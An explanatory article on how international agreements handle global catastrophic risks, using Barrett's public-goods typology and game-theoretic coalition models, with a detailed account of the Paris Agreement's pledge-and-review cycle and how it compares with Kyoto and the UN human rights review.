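# Pledge-and-review and other treaty designs for global catastrophic risks

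## Why is it hard for states to cooperate against global catastrophes?

In a pledge-and-review agreement, each party to an international deal sets its own commitment, and the parties periodically review everyone's pledges and performance. The Paris Agreement on climate change is the best-known case. Other designs rely on jointly negotiated targets, trade penalties or inspections. States have tried all of these against global catastrophic risks, which are dangers that could kill a large share of humanity or cripple civilisation worldwide. Examples are a nuclear war whose soot blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, a pandemic far deadlier than Covid-19, and a large asteroid impact.

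Definitions of a global catastrophe use very different death tolls, which Sundaram and Mani (2025) trace in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review written for the UN's disaster-risk office. An early and much-used definition, by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, set the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation used a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people today. Kemp and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, proposed a quarter, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, and acknowledged that such percentages are partly arbitrary. Covid-19 killed about 20 million people on the higher estimates, which meets the lowest threshold but is far below the others. The influenza of 1918 killed 5.4% of humanity at the highest estimate of 100 million deaths, which is also less than a tenth.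 Most evidence about cooperation against global catastrophes therefore comes from smaller disasters.

### Public goods and free riding

Protection from a global catastrophe is a public good, because one country can benefit from it without leaving less for the others, and nobody can exclude a country from it. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Scott Barrett, an economist then at Johns Hopkins University, explained why this tempts each country to free ride on protection that others pay for. A government can tax people to pay for defence and jail those who evade the tax, but nobody has that power over countries.

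An example with invented numbers shows how strong the temptation not to act can be. Two states can each take a protective measure. A state that takes it loses 3 units, and each of the two states gains 2.

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A does not pay** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to pay towards reducing a shared risk. Each is better off by 1 if it keeps its money, whatever the other does. So both keep their money and gain nothing, although each would have gained 1 if both had paid. Game theorists call this the prisoners' dilemma. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation*, noted that the best joint outcome may not be sustained without a central authority, and cannot be if the game is played only once.

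Two neighbours that deal with each other year after year can still cooperate. The United States and Canada, for example, can agree to clean up the Great Lakes on the condition that each will stop if the other does. The threat is believable because a state that cleans up alone gets a payoff of −1 and does better by stopping.

The same threat doesn't work with ten states. If all ten pay, each gets 20 in benefits, spends 3 and keeps 17. If one drops out, it gets 18 and the other nine still get 15 each. To punish the deserter, all nine would have to stop paying and fall to 0, so the deserter can expect them to continue. Something similar happened with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrial countries. The United States declined to ratify it, and most of the others went ahead without the United States.

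### Four kinds of public good

Some dangers don't fit that table. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods by whose effort determines whether the world gets them. The table below condenses four of his categories, as reproduced by AI Impacts (2016), a research group's blog. A fifth covers common standards, such as those for oil tankers, which states mostly follow without compulsion once enough others have adopted them.

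| Kind of good | Supply depends on | Example | What an agreement has to do | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all states | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Fix each state's share and help poorer states pay | Yes |
| Weakest link | The state that does least | Eradicating smallpox | Set a minimum for everybody | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
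| Single best effort | One capable state or coalition | Deflecting an asteroid | Settle what to do and who pays | Not normally |
| Mutual restraint | States not doing something | Not testing nuclear weapons | Agree on what is off limits | Yes |

Aggregate-effort problems come closest to the prisoners' dilemma. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, and a state that cuts a tonne bears the whole cost but gets only a small share of the benefit. Cuts in one group of countries can also raise emissions elsewhere, as polluting industry moves to countries without emissions limits.

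The ozone layer also belongs in this category, yet states protected it, so the category alone does not determine how hard cooperation will be. Barrett gives much of the credit to the design of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, called that account plausible but incomplete because ozone-destroying chemicals, unlike fossil fuels, had cheap substitutes. Barrett himself cites a figure that gives this objection some support. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States would gain 65 times what it spent even if it made the treaty's cuts alone. Barrett replies that the later, deeper cuts cost more and brought smaller benefits, and that by then the treaty's design was keeping states from leaving.

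Smallpox eradication is the standard example of a weakest-link problem. In 1967 the disease still killed between 1.5 and 2 million people a year, and one surviving pocket anywhere would have undone the work everywhere else. An ordinary treaty suits such a task badly because any state may decline to join. But the incentives to cooperate were stronger than in the two-state example. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had strong reason to finish, since it too could then stop vaccinating. Some poor countries lacked the means to do so. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinated the campaign, and outside aid came to $98 million.

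In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett cites a 1988 estimate by Fenner and colleagues that smallpox eradication was worth about $1.35 billion a year to the world. Discounted at 3%, those benefits have a present value of $45 billion, or 459 times the international aid spent on eradication. The ratio falls to roughly 150 to one after including spending by the countries where smallpox was still endemic, which paid about two-thirds of the cost. Despite this high return, the aid nearly failed to arrive. The WHO's members voted to make about a third of it compulsory, but voluntary donations came in slowly, even when the disease survived only in the Horn of Africa. Barrett attributes this partly to free riding but more to governments not understanding how much they stood to gain.

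Countries' incentives are different when protection depends on a single best effort. Suppose deflecting an asteroid costs C. If the country with the most to lose values its safety at more than C, it has reason to act alone, and everyone else gets the protection free. If C is more than any one country would pay but less than all of them together would, they have to pool their money. An agreement then has to settle how much each country pays, though it seldom has to force anyone. Much of the practical work is sharing information. Sundaram and Mani recount that when astronomers gave asteroid 2024 YR4 a more than 1% chance of hitting the Earth, an international warning network passed data to governments and organised further observations, which had ruled out the danger by April 2025. Barrett puts geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, in the same category, though there is also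 a risk that one state could do it against its neighbours' wishes.

Mutual restraint costs little money, so states don't have to agree on who pays. But each state has to believe that its rivals are holding back too, which makes cooperation difficult. A treaty can formally ban an action, but shared norms sometimes restrain states just as well. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although AI Impacts, citing Barrett's book, reports that doing so would have brought a military advantage in some conflicts.

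### How a treaty binds

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. When a treaty involves many countries, a government usually signs it first and formally commits the state later by ratifying it. Negotiators often also set a threshold of ratifications that must be met before the treaty takes effect. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the listed chemicals. WHO regulations, by contrast, bind every member that does not expressly reject them. States can decline to join under either arrangement, and in practice they can also leave. The United States and Russia have abandoned several of their arms treaties with each other, and North Korea used to belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

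A legally binding treaty obliges a state under international law to do what the treaty requires for as long as the state is a party, but there is no world police force to enforce this duty. The International Health Regulations, the WHO's rules on outbreaks, are legally binding, yet Sundaram and Mani cite a finding that many countries applied them only in part or deliberately ignored them, and no body made them comply. The UN Security Council can enforce the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has acted only against the spread of weapons and never on the promise to disarm made by the five recognised nuclear powers, which all hold vetoes on the Council.

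Enforcement does not always need a central authority. MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, requires tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks instead of flushing oily water into the sea. Anyone can see whether a ship has these tanks, and ports can refuse ships that don't. In 2006, Barrett judged compliance with this rule to be perfect. Earlier attempts to limit how much oil ships released had failed because nobody could watch them at sea.

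An agreement's effect depends on how many states join (participation), how far it changes what they would have done anyway (depth), and whether they do what they promised (compliance). A treaty can do well on two of these and still achieve almost nothing. For example, when the lung disease SARS broke out in China in 2002, the authorities kept it secret and it spread abroad. China was bound by the health regulations then in force, but it did not break their reporting rules, because these covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. WHO members have since revised the list.

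The three also conflict. A state can stay out of a treaty it expects to be too costly, so negotiators who want every state to join are under pressure to ask for less. Barrett's Task Force chapter says Kyoto failed on all three counts: it did not attract key countries, negotiators diluted it to keep others, and it gave its members almost no reason to comply. A treaty's success can also strengthen the incentive to stay out. The more an Atlantic tuna agreement restores the stock, the more a country outside it gains by sending boats. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* (2021), an economic study of climate agreements, lists three incentives that a treaty has to supply: to ratify a deep commitment, to remain a member, and to comply.

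Catastrophic risks add a problem of timing, because states pay for prevention now and much of the benefit comes later. The 1988 American forecast for the ozone layer projected losses of 1% by 2000 and 50% by 2100 without controls, compared with 0.8% and 1.2% under the Montreal Protocol. For a government signing in 1987, the projected benefit was therefore 0.2 percentage points of ozone by 2000 and almost 49 points by 2100, mostly for people not yet born. Sundaram and Mani report the argument that future generations stand to gain most from reducing catastrophic risks. Those generations cannot take part in the negotiations, and a government today can leave prevention to its successors as easily as to other states.

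### Which risks do agreements cover?

International coverage of global catastrophic risks is patchy and does not follow the size of the danger. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) mapped the treaties and organisations that dealt with each risk as of 2019. Many agreements covered climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics, and biological and chemical weapons, but they left gaps. No climate treaty provided for a rapid response to a tipping point, a threshold past which change feeds on itself. Arms treaties had shrunk nuclear arsenals, though probably not enough to rule out a nuclear winter after an all-out war. The ban on biological weapons had no inspection system. The version of the chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk* singles out the ozone treaties as the success among environmental agreements.

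Only a light framework covered asteroids, and it worked reasonably well for spotting and tracking them but hardly dealt with surviving an impact. Super-volcanic eruptions had even less coverage, although Rhodes and Kemp estimated that they occur about once every 17,000 years, compared with once every several hundred thousand years for a globally catastrophic asteroid impact. They found no world body with a mandate to manage the volcanic risk, and networks of volcanologists did most of that work. A 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity discouraged large-scale use of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The decision was not binding, and the United States does not belong to the convention.

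In 2019, advanced AI was among the global catastrophic risks least covered by international agreements. No international law governed the development of human-level systems, there were almost no rules on cyberwarfare, and talks on autonomous weapons had produced nothing. The assessment of AI has become outdated fastest, because states and companies have made a series of AI pledges since then.

No overarching treaty covered nitrogen and phosphorus pollution or freshwater use, both of which wear down the ecosystems people depend on. Wetlands did have a treaty, the Ramsar Convention of 1971, under which each country volunteers the sites it will protect. The chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk* describes this arrangement as largely pledge and review, without effective means of enforcement.

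## How does a pledge-and-review agreement work?

Japan proposed pledge-and-review for climate change in June 1991, during talks in Geneva to draft the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the parent treaty of the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The United States opposed binding limits on emissions, while other industrialized countries wanted targets with dates. *June 23, 1991* (2025), a post on the climate history blog All Our Yesterdays, quotes an account of Japan's compromise, in which states would sign a convention without commitments, pledge what they could, and review the pledges at agreed intervals. The UN's archive entry for Japan's paper, in UNFCCC's *Set of informal papers provided by delegations* (1991), describes pledge and review as a possible way to implement commitments under the convention, so Japan may have meant it to work alongside some agreed commitments.

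The 1992 Rio climate convention gave rich countries no timetable for cutting emissions, and emissions kept rising. They also rose while Kyoto's binding targets were in force. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that voluntary pledges are the worse design, although All Our Yesterdays concludes that pledge-and-review was always going to fail.

### Why did negotiators give up common targets?

After Kyoto, negotiators hoped to agree on stricter targets and extend them to more countries. *The Paris Agreement and the new logic of international climate politics* (Falkner, 2016) explains why they failed. Binding targets turned the talks into a dispute over who would bear the cost. Canada left the protocol, and Japan and Russia refused new targets. Developing countries had no targets, and those with fast-growing economies did not want limits that might slow their growth. One of them, China, became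 the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in 2006.

In *Paris*, Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016) also blame how the talks worked. Diplomats had set Kyoto's precise numbers with little input from domestic politics, and governments then had to defend those numbers at home. The talks also ran by consensus, because states had never agreed on voting rules, so even a small country could block a deal.

Both problems came up at the 2009 Copenhagen conference. After two weeks of deadlock, a few leaders, including US President Barack Obama and Chinese Premier Wen Jiabao, wrote a short accord based on voluntary pledges. A handful of states, none of them a major emitter, stopped the conference from adopting it. Yet six years later in Paris, governments accepted an agreement with the same core features.

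Milkoreit's *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* traces the agreement's pledge-and-review form to the US Senate, which must approve any treaty that creates new legal obligations for the United States and was unlikely to approve this one. Obama therefore needed an agreement he could join without the Senate, which ruled out binding targets. He also needed China, since no climate agreement could work without the largest emitter. The United States and China announced their climate plans together in November 2014, a year before the Paris conference. Skilful French diplomacy and cheaper solar power made a deal easier, but they do not explain its form.

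### The Paris cycle, step by step

The cycle starts with a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), which each party must submit every five years under Article 4 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*. The treaty's secretariat records it in a public registry. Governments agreed to submit their pledges nine to twelve months before the relevant annual conference, which gives the secretariat time to compile them. Each party chooses its own target, and a developing country can make its pledge conditional on outside help. By 2024, 111 of the 195 parties had submitted conditional pledges (Kustova, Dietz and colleagues, *The Paris Agreement Turns 10*, 2025).

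Article 13 requires each party to provide an inventory of its emissions and the information needed to track progress towards its pledge. Most parties must do this every two years, but the least developed countries and small island states can decide when to report. Experts nominated by governments check the report and suggest improvements. Their task under Article 13 does not include judging whether the pledge was ambitious enough. Other governments then discuss the party's progress in a peer review.

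These reviews have fallen behind. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) reports that 37 parties took part in the peer-review session in mid-2026 and another 37 were due to take part in November. Even then, 108 parties would still be waiting for a discussion of their first reports, although second reports are due on 31 December 2026.

Under Article 14, the parties hold a global stocktake every five years to assess their collective progress, without rating individual countries. The first one ended in 2023, a year before the first two-yearly reports were due, so it relied on older information. It resulted in a call for countries to contribute to goals such as tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 and moving away from fossil fuels in energy systems.

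Each party must explain in its next pledge how the stocktake informed it. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) covers 64 new pledges. Governments wrote in 88% of them that the stocktake had informed the pledge, and gave details in 80%. C2ES (2025), an American climate policy group, applied a stricter test to the 29 pledges available in August 2025. It looked for policies or numbers that clearly matched one of the stocktake's goals, and found at least one in 17 pledges. About three-quarters of the 29 did not mention phasing out fossil fuel subsidies, which is one of those goals.

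A committee of experts set up under Article 15 of the Paris Agreement deals with parties that fail to meet their procedural duties. It must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", so it sends letters and reminders and offers consultations. Its workload grew sharply in 2025, when it opened 208 cases, because only 13 of the 195 parties had submitted their new pledges by the February deadline and many had not submitted their first reports. By July 2026, 149 parties had submitted new pledges and 45 had not.

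The committee presents these later submissions as results of its work. Its letters may have helped, but 75 of the new pledges arrived between October 2025 and March 2026, a period that included the annual climate conference in Brazil. Many governments would probably have submitted their pledges around then anyway.

The cycle then begins again with a new pledge, next due in February 2030. Under Article 4, each pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last, an expectation known as the ratchet. The verb matters because, in the agreement, "shall" normally creates a legal duty, "should" makes a recommendation, and "will" expresses an expectation. Falkner recounts that the talks nearly failed in their last hours because one clause used "shall" instead of "should", and that the French chair resolved the problem by declaring it a typing error.

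| Step | Article | Key wording | Is it a legal duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit a pledge every five years | 4(2), 4(9) | "shall" | Yes |
| Take domestic measures aimed at meeting it | 4(2) | "shall pursue" | Yes, but only to try |
| Reach the target | 4(2) | "intends to achieve" | No |
| Make the next pledge stronger | 4(3) | "will" | No, it is an expectation |
| Set an economy-wide target for cutting emissions (developed countries) | 4(4) | "should" | No |
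| Report emissions and progress | 13(7) | "shall" | Yes |
| Undergo expert review and join the peer review | 13(11) | "shall" | Yes |
| Take the stocktake into account | 4(9), 14(3) | "shall" | Yes, but each party decides how |

The United Kingdom has been through one full round. In December 2020 it pledged to cut its emissions to at least 68% below their 1990 level by 2030. The global stocktake ended in December 2023, and the government submitted its first two-yearly report a year later. In January 2025 it pledged a cut of at least 81% by 2035, making it one of the 13 parties that met the deadline. The 81% figure came from the Climate Change Committee, the government's official adviser. The next pledge is due in February 2030, before anyone can know whether the country has met its 2030 target. Missing that target would not break international law.

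### How could review change what governments do?

Since nobody can force a party to reach its target, the design depends on review changing what governments want to do. The simplest way review can do this is by providing information. A government that can see others cutting emissions has less reason to fear that it is acting alone. Keohane and Oppenheimer expect that without such openness, governments would quietly break their promises and issue misleading statements. But Falkner warns that if reviews keep showing that countries miss their pledges, trust will fall and the next pledges may be weaker.

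Reciprocity is harder to arrange for the climate than for the Great Lakes. The European Union, for example, can't credibly threaten to pollute more when others fall short, because its voters want cuts. Falkner hopes for a "soft reciprocity" in which ambitious countries go first and others respond by raising their own pledges. Keohane and Oppenheimer put more weight on bargaining, in which rich countries can offer money, technology and deeper cuts of their own, and emerging economies can offer to limit their fast-growing emissions in return.

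A government may also care about its reputation. A small state that supports a climate treaty backed by the United States and China can expect them to be more sympathetic when it asks for aid. Large states have proved less sensitive to such pressure. The United States rejected Kyoto in 2001 despite worldwide condemnation, and Canada ignored protests when it left the protocol. Falkner points out that both governments objected in principle to internationally agreed, binding targets. A government that misses a target it set itself can't raise that objection, although he doubts that embarrassment alone will outweigh strong domestic interests.

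Pressure at home may matter more. Campaigners, journalists and opposition parties can try to hold a government to its published pledge, and courts can become involved where a parliament has written the pledge into law. Keohane and Oppenheimer argue that the agreement's effect depends mainly on whether domestic groups can use it this way. Such pressure is weakest in countries that restrict independent organisations, so review may have the least effect where governments face little other scrutiny.

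### Learning and the case for voluntary pledges

Governments can also learn from one another's attempts. In *Making the Paris Process More Effective* (2016), law professor Charles Sabel and political scientist David Victor base their case for voluntary pledges on this. They argue that no government knows in advance which climate policies will work, what they will cost or how long voters will support them. A cautious government facing a binding target will therefore promise little or block the deal. If it can revise its goals later, it has less to fear from trying something difficult.

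An alternative called experimentalist governance starts with a group that agrees a problem is urgent but doesn't know how to solve it. The group sets a provisional goal and divides the problem into smaller parts, such as deforestation caused by palm oil. Governments, firms and local bodies try different solutions, on the condition that they report what happened. Their peers compare the results, spread what worked and drop what failed. The group then tightens, relaxes or extends the goal and repeats the process.

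Sabel and Victor cite the Montreal Protocol as a successful example. In 1987 nobody knew how quickly industry could replace every ozone-destroying chemical or what that would cost. The treaty's expert committees gathered evidence on substitutes, and the parties adjusted their goals as they learned more. Countries could also make some changes to their own commitments when no good substitute was available yet.

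The method still needs a threat, because some participants would rather not find a solution. Sabel and Victor call this threat a penalty default, meaning a severe sanction, such as exclusion from a valuable market, for those who persistently refuse to share information or take part in good faith. The Paris Agreement has no such penalty, so their argument supports a tougher design than the one governments adopted. They also described the first Paris pledges as "a mess" with no common format, and thought a strong review system was nearly impossible as long as every party had to agree to it. They suggested that willing countries, such as Denmark and Uruguay, volunteer for thorough reviews outside the UN.

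Falkner defends the Paris design on more practical grounds. No one could force the major powers into deep cuts, and many of them were already acting for their own reasons. He cites a count of climate laws and policies worldwide, which rose from 426 in 2009 to 804 at the end of 2014, while most large emitters had no binding target. Pledges based on such policies are easier to carry out than targets negotiated at a conference. They also give every country a reason to join, and the agreement took effect in less than a year.

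The same feature can make pledges shallow, since a government can promise what it already planned to do. Keohane and Oppenheimer found that the first pledges ranged from ambitious plans to little more than business as usual. They write that the process could lead rich countries to make costly cuts themselves and pay for real cuts elsewhere, or it could lead poorer countries to pretend to fight climate change while rich ones pretend to pay them for it. The treaty text allows either outcome, so in their view it only makes progress possible.

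### A different kind of review: human rights

States use a similar method for human rights. Since 2008, the UN Human Rights Council has run the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine the record of every UN member. Other governments question the state under review and make recommendations, and the state then announces which recommendations it accepts. The order differs under the Paris Agreement, where a party writes its pledge first and faces review afterwards.

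| | Paris Agreement | Universal Periodic Review |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Experts, then other parties | Other governments |
| What do they use? | The party's own reports | The state's report, UN findings and submissions from independent groups |
| How often? | Reports every two years, new pledges every five | About every four and a half years |
| How publicly? | The secretariat publishes reports and review results | The UN broadcasts the session online |
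| What follows? | Another report, and letters from the committee if documents are missing | The next review covers progress on earlier recommendations; reports in between are optional |

The human rights process makes it harder for a government to control the discussion. Independent groups can give the reviewers evidence, and any UN member can raise a subject that the government left out of its own report. But the government still decides which recommendations to accept. It can accept those it already intended to follow and reject the rest, so carrying out a high share of the accepted recommendations would not prove much on its own.

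Keohane and Oppenheimer cite research on human rights institutions, which have little means of enforcement and which states often disobey. Groups inside a country can sometimes use international norms as "hooks" to draw attention to abuses and shame their compatriots into better conduct. Climate campaigners could use Paris pledges in the same way. Their task is harder in one respect, because supporting human rights institutions costs governments little, whereas deep emissions cuts mean higher energy prices and taxes for the voters whose support the campaigners need.

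## What does theory predict about voluntary pledges?

Only two global agreements have set out countries' emission cuts, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and two cases are too few to show which design works better. Economists therefore also use game theory. They write down what each state gains and loses, then work out which agreements no state would want to leave or break. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) surveys this work. Harstad, an economist at Stanford University, also built the main model of pledge-and-review.

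### Why self-enforcing agreements stay small

An agreement is self-enforcing if no party gains by leaving or breaking it, given how the others would respond. In the early 1990s, Scott Barrett and several other economists found that in a standard model only a few states join such agreements.

A hypothetical example with ten identical states shows why. Each state chooses how much to abate, meaning how far to cut its emissions. Each unit any state abates is worth 1 to each of the ten. Abating q units costs a state q²/2, so the first units cost little and each further unit costs more. If the ten states abate Q units in total, a state that abates q units gets a payoff of Q − q²/2.

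If each of the 10 states acts in its own interest, it abates 1 unit, because any further unit would cost it more than the 1 it gains. Total abatement is then 10, and each state's payoff is 9.5. But each unit is worth 10 to the whole group, so the states would do best if each abated 10 units. Total abatement would then be 100, and each state's payoff would be 50.

Now suppose k states form a coalition and choose the cuts that maximize their combined payoff. Each member abates k units, and each outsider still abates 1. If a member leaves, each remaining member abates k − 1 units.

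| Members | Total abatement | Member's payoff | Its payoff if it leaves | Does it stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 | Yes, just |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 | No |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 21.5 | No |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 | No |

A state that leaves a coalition of four cuts its abatement from 4 to 1, which saves it 7.5. The other three members each cut theirs from 4 to 3, so total abatement falls by 6, and the state loses benefits worth 6. It saves more than it loses, so it leaves. In a coalition of three, the saving and the loss are both 4. For a coalition of size k, the saving is (k² − 1)/2 and the loss is 2(k − 1), so the saving is larger whenever k is more than three.

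The largest stable coalition therefore has three members and raises total abatement from 10 to 16, compared with 100 under full cooperation. Harstad shows that the coalition stays at three members even if abatement becomes more valuable or more expensive for everyone, because the gain and loss from leaving change in proportion. Other assumptions about costs and benefits can produce larger coalitions. But Barrett notes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013) that in two common versions of the model, all states cooperate fully only when full cooperation is hardly better than acting alone.

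Real agreements are often much larger than three, which economists call a paradox. Pledge-and-review offers one possible explanation.

### What changes when each state writes its own pledge?

Members of the coalition above choose cuts that are best for the whole group. Economists often use this assumption to represent negotiations like those at Kyoto, where governments made concessions in return for concessions from others. In *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad 2018), each state proposes only its own contribution. All states announce their pledges at the same time, and each then accepts or rejects the whole set. If any state rejects it, the process starts again after a delay.

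If every state knew exactly how patient the others were, this procedure would achieve nothing. States would rather agree now than wait, so they would accept a pledge from another state that was slightly lower than they had expected. Each state could therefore lower its own pledge a little without risking rejection, and pledges would keep falling until every state promised only what it would have done anyway.

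Uncertainty makes the pledges larger. A state that doesn't know how much delay the others will tolerate can lower the risk of rejection by promising more. It then acts as if it gave the other members' payoffs a weight, w, between 0 (it considers only itself) and 1 (it counts their payoffs as fully as its own). Harstad finds that w is below ½ under fairly ordinary assumptions and close to zero when there is little uncertainty.

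The step in which states accept or reject the pledges fits the first Paris round better than later ones. Governments announced their first pledges before they signed the agreement, and a few states had already blocked the Copenhagen accord. Today, countries don't need each other's approval for new pledges, so fear of rejection gives them less reason to promise more, and if later pledges are ambitious, there is probably another reason.

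### Broad but shallow, or narrow but deep?

The ten-state example can illustrate the effect of w, although it simplifies the full model, which also covers many periods and investment in clean technology. A member of a coalition of k states now abates 1 + w(k − 1) units, and the coalition is stable if k is no more than 1 + 2/w. A lower w makes each pledge smaller, so a member saves less by leaving and more states are willing to join.

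| Weight w | Largest stable coalition | Each member abates | Total abatement | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| ½ | 5 | 3 | 20 | 15.5 | 19.5 |
| 2/9 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 25.5 | – |
| 0.05 | 10 | 1.45 | 14.5 | 13.4 | – |

As w falls from 1 to 2/9, each member still abates 3 units, because the larger membership makes up for the lower weight. Total abatement nearly doubles, from 16 to 30, so a less demanding procedure can protect the climate better.

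But at w = 2/9 all ten states have joined, so any further fall in w only makes the pledges smaller. At w = 0.05 the total is 14.5, which is less than the three-member coalition achieves with seven states free riding. The ten-state agreement achieves more than that coalition only if w is above about 0.07.

Economists describe this as a choice between "broad but shallow" and "narrow but deep" agreements. States can disagree about it even when they are otherwise identical. At w = 0.05, switching to the broad agreement would raise the payoffs of the narrow coalition's three members from 11.5 to 13.4. The seven outsiders would lose, because they could no longer benefit from the other three's deep cuts at so little cost to themselves. Total abatement would also fall. So the countries that make the largest cuts under a narrow agreement may favour a broad one even if it does less for the climate.

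Shallow pledges are also easier to keep. In Harstad's model, states interact repeatedly, and if any state breaks a pledge, all of them permanently go back to acting alone. Keeping a pledge is then worthwhile if w is at most 2δ, where δ is how much a state values a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. δ must be at least ½ to sustain group-optimal cuts (w = 1), but only 1/9 to sustain pledges with w = 2/9. If breaches can go unnoticed, states can sustain only smaller cuts.

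Carrying out that threat would also hurt the states that make it, so they might negotiate a new deal instead. Barrett argues that when states can renegotiate, enforcement is generally weak even in a repeated game.

### Does the theory explain the move from Kyoto to Paris?

Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, applies the model to the shift from Kyoto to Paris. Kyoto set binding targets for 37 countries, while 195 made pledges under Paris. Since the 1990s, some developing countries had become large emitters, which made broad participation more valuable. Seven of Kyoto's original industrial countries also stayed out of its second round of targets, which left fewer countries that could be relied on to take part under any treaty design.

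A rough calculation shows how the two changes could lead countries to prefer Paris to Kyoto. Harstad sets w at 1 for Kyoto and at 1/97 for Paris. Countries committed to taking part in either kind of treaty then prefer the Kyoto design if there are 37 of them, but Paris if there are 28 or fewer. The model could also explain why developing countries wanted to keep Kyoto, which exempted them from targets, and why Kyoto's targets were legally binding while the shallower Paris pledges were not.

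This is an explanation after the fact and not much of a test. The value 1/97 is based on the Paris Agreement's membership, as the weight at which 195 countries would join. At w = 1 the model allows a coalition of only three, so Harstad gets the 37 Kyoto countries by assuming that they were committed. The committed countries' preference for Paris also doesn't show that Paris cuts emissions more. The model's formula implies that 28 countries under the Kyoto design would make almost twice the extra cuts of 195 countries under Paris, but the 28 prefer Paris because their own burden falls so much. Harstad acknowledges that committed countries may switch to pledge-and-review too soon from the world's point of view.

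Eichner and Schopf (2020), in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, reached a less favourable result by changing one assumption. In Harstad's 2020 model, the cost of investing in green energy depends only on how much a country invests, while Eichner and Schopf let it also depend on how much green technology the country already has. This change matters because of the hold-up problem. A country that builds many wind farms before a new round of talks can cut emissions cheaply, so the others can press it to accept a tougher target. Countries that foresee this will invest less as the talks approach.

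The hold-up problem can help keep a coalition together. If one country stays out, the others may sign only a short-term agreement and wait for that country to return. They invest little in the meantime, and the free rider suffers from the resulting emissions. This threat can make a coalition of 37 countries stable even at w = 1, without assuming that some countries are committed.

Eichner and Schopf then looked at the combinations of costs, patience and w for which the model produces 37 members under Kyoto and 195 under Paris. These combinations fall into three groups. In two of them, a member country is always better off with the Kyoto design. In the third, Kyoto is better for members if w is below 0.0174. At that value, each of the 195 Paris members does about 4.4 times as much energy saving and investment in green technology as it would alone, while each of the 37 Kyoto members does 37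 times as much. A year later, Eichner and Schopf (2021) concluded that for many possible economies the Kyoto design makes some countries better off and none worse off.

The comparison therefore depends on how the cost of green investment varies and on a weight that nobody has measured directly. In both models, Kyoto also requires much deeper cuts than the real agreement, which asked industrial countries to cut emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels. Neither model settles whether Paris was a mistake, but together they show that near-universal membership is poor evidence of success, because very low ambition can produce it.

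### Can a known threshold make cooperation easier?

In the examples so far, every unit of abatement is worth the same. Some catastrophes may instead begin suddenly at a threshold, such as a temperature beyond which an ice sheet is lost. Barrett shows that such a threshold can remove much of the temptation to free ride.

Suppose that the ten states each lose 100 if total abatement is below 120. They can avoid this catastrophe by abating 12 each, which gives each a payoff of 48. A state that cuts its own abatement to 1 saves 71.5 in costs but loses 11 from the lower total abatement and another 100 from the catastrophe, so no state gains by dropping out.

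Yet if the other nine abate only 1 each, the tenth is better off also abating only 1 than raising the total to 120 alone. Both outcomes are stable, and every state prefers the one without the catastrophe. States now face a coordination problem, and a treaty is well suited to solving it, because they need to agree on a plan and trust that the others know it, but do not need to punish anyone. The treaty can even be written so that a state would be worse off leaving. If one state left, the other nine could reduce their abatement slightly, to about 11.7 each, and the tenth would rather abate about 15 than let the catastrophe happen.

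This works only if each state's loss is large enough, which in the example means at least 60.5. If the loss is between 2 and 60.5, the ten states would still be better off together if they avoided the catastrophe, but each would gain by leaving the work to the others. Barrett finds that treaties seldom solve the problem in that range.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss makes little difference. If the loss could be either 50 or 150 with equal probability, states that care about the average would act as though it were 100. But uncertainty about the threshold can make the agreement collapse. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 110 and 130. When a state abates one unit less, the chance of catastrophe rises by five percentage points. The state loses 5 on average from the added risk and 1 from the missing unit, for a total of 6. Its twelfth unit of abatement costs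 about 12, so it cuts back, and so does every other state. Once total abatement is below 110, the catastrophe is certain, and each state returns to abating 1.

The ten states would now be best off abating 130 in total, to be safe, but they abate only 10. For all of them to keep to 130, each state's loss would have to be at least 240, four times the loss needed when they knew the threshold. Laboratory tests by Barrett and Dannenberg support the prediction that cooperation depends on how uncertain the threshold is.

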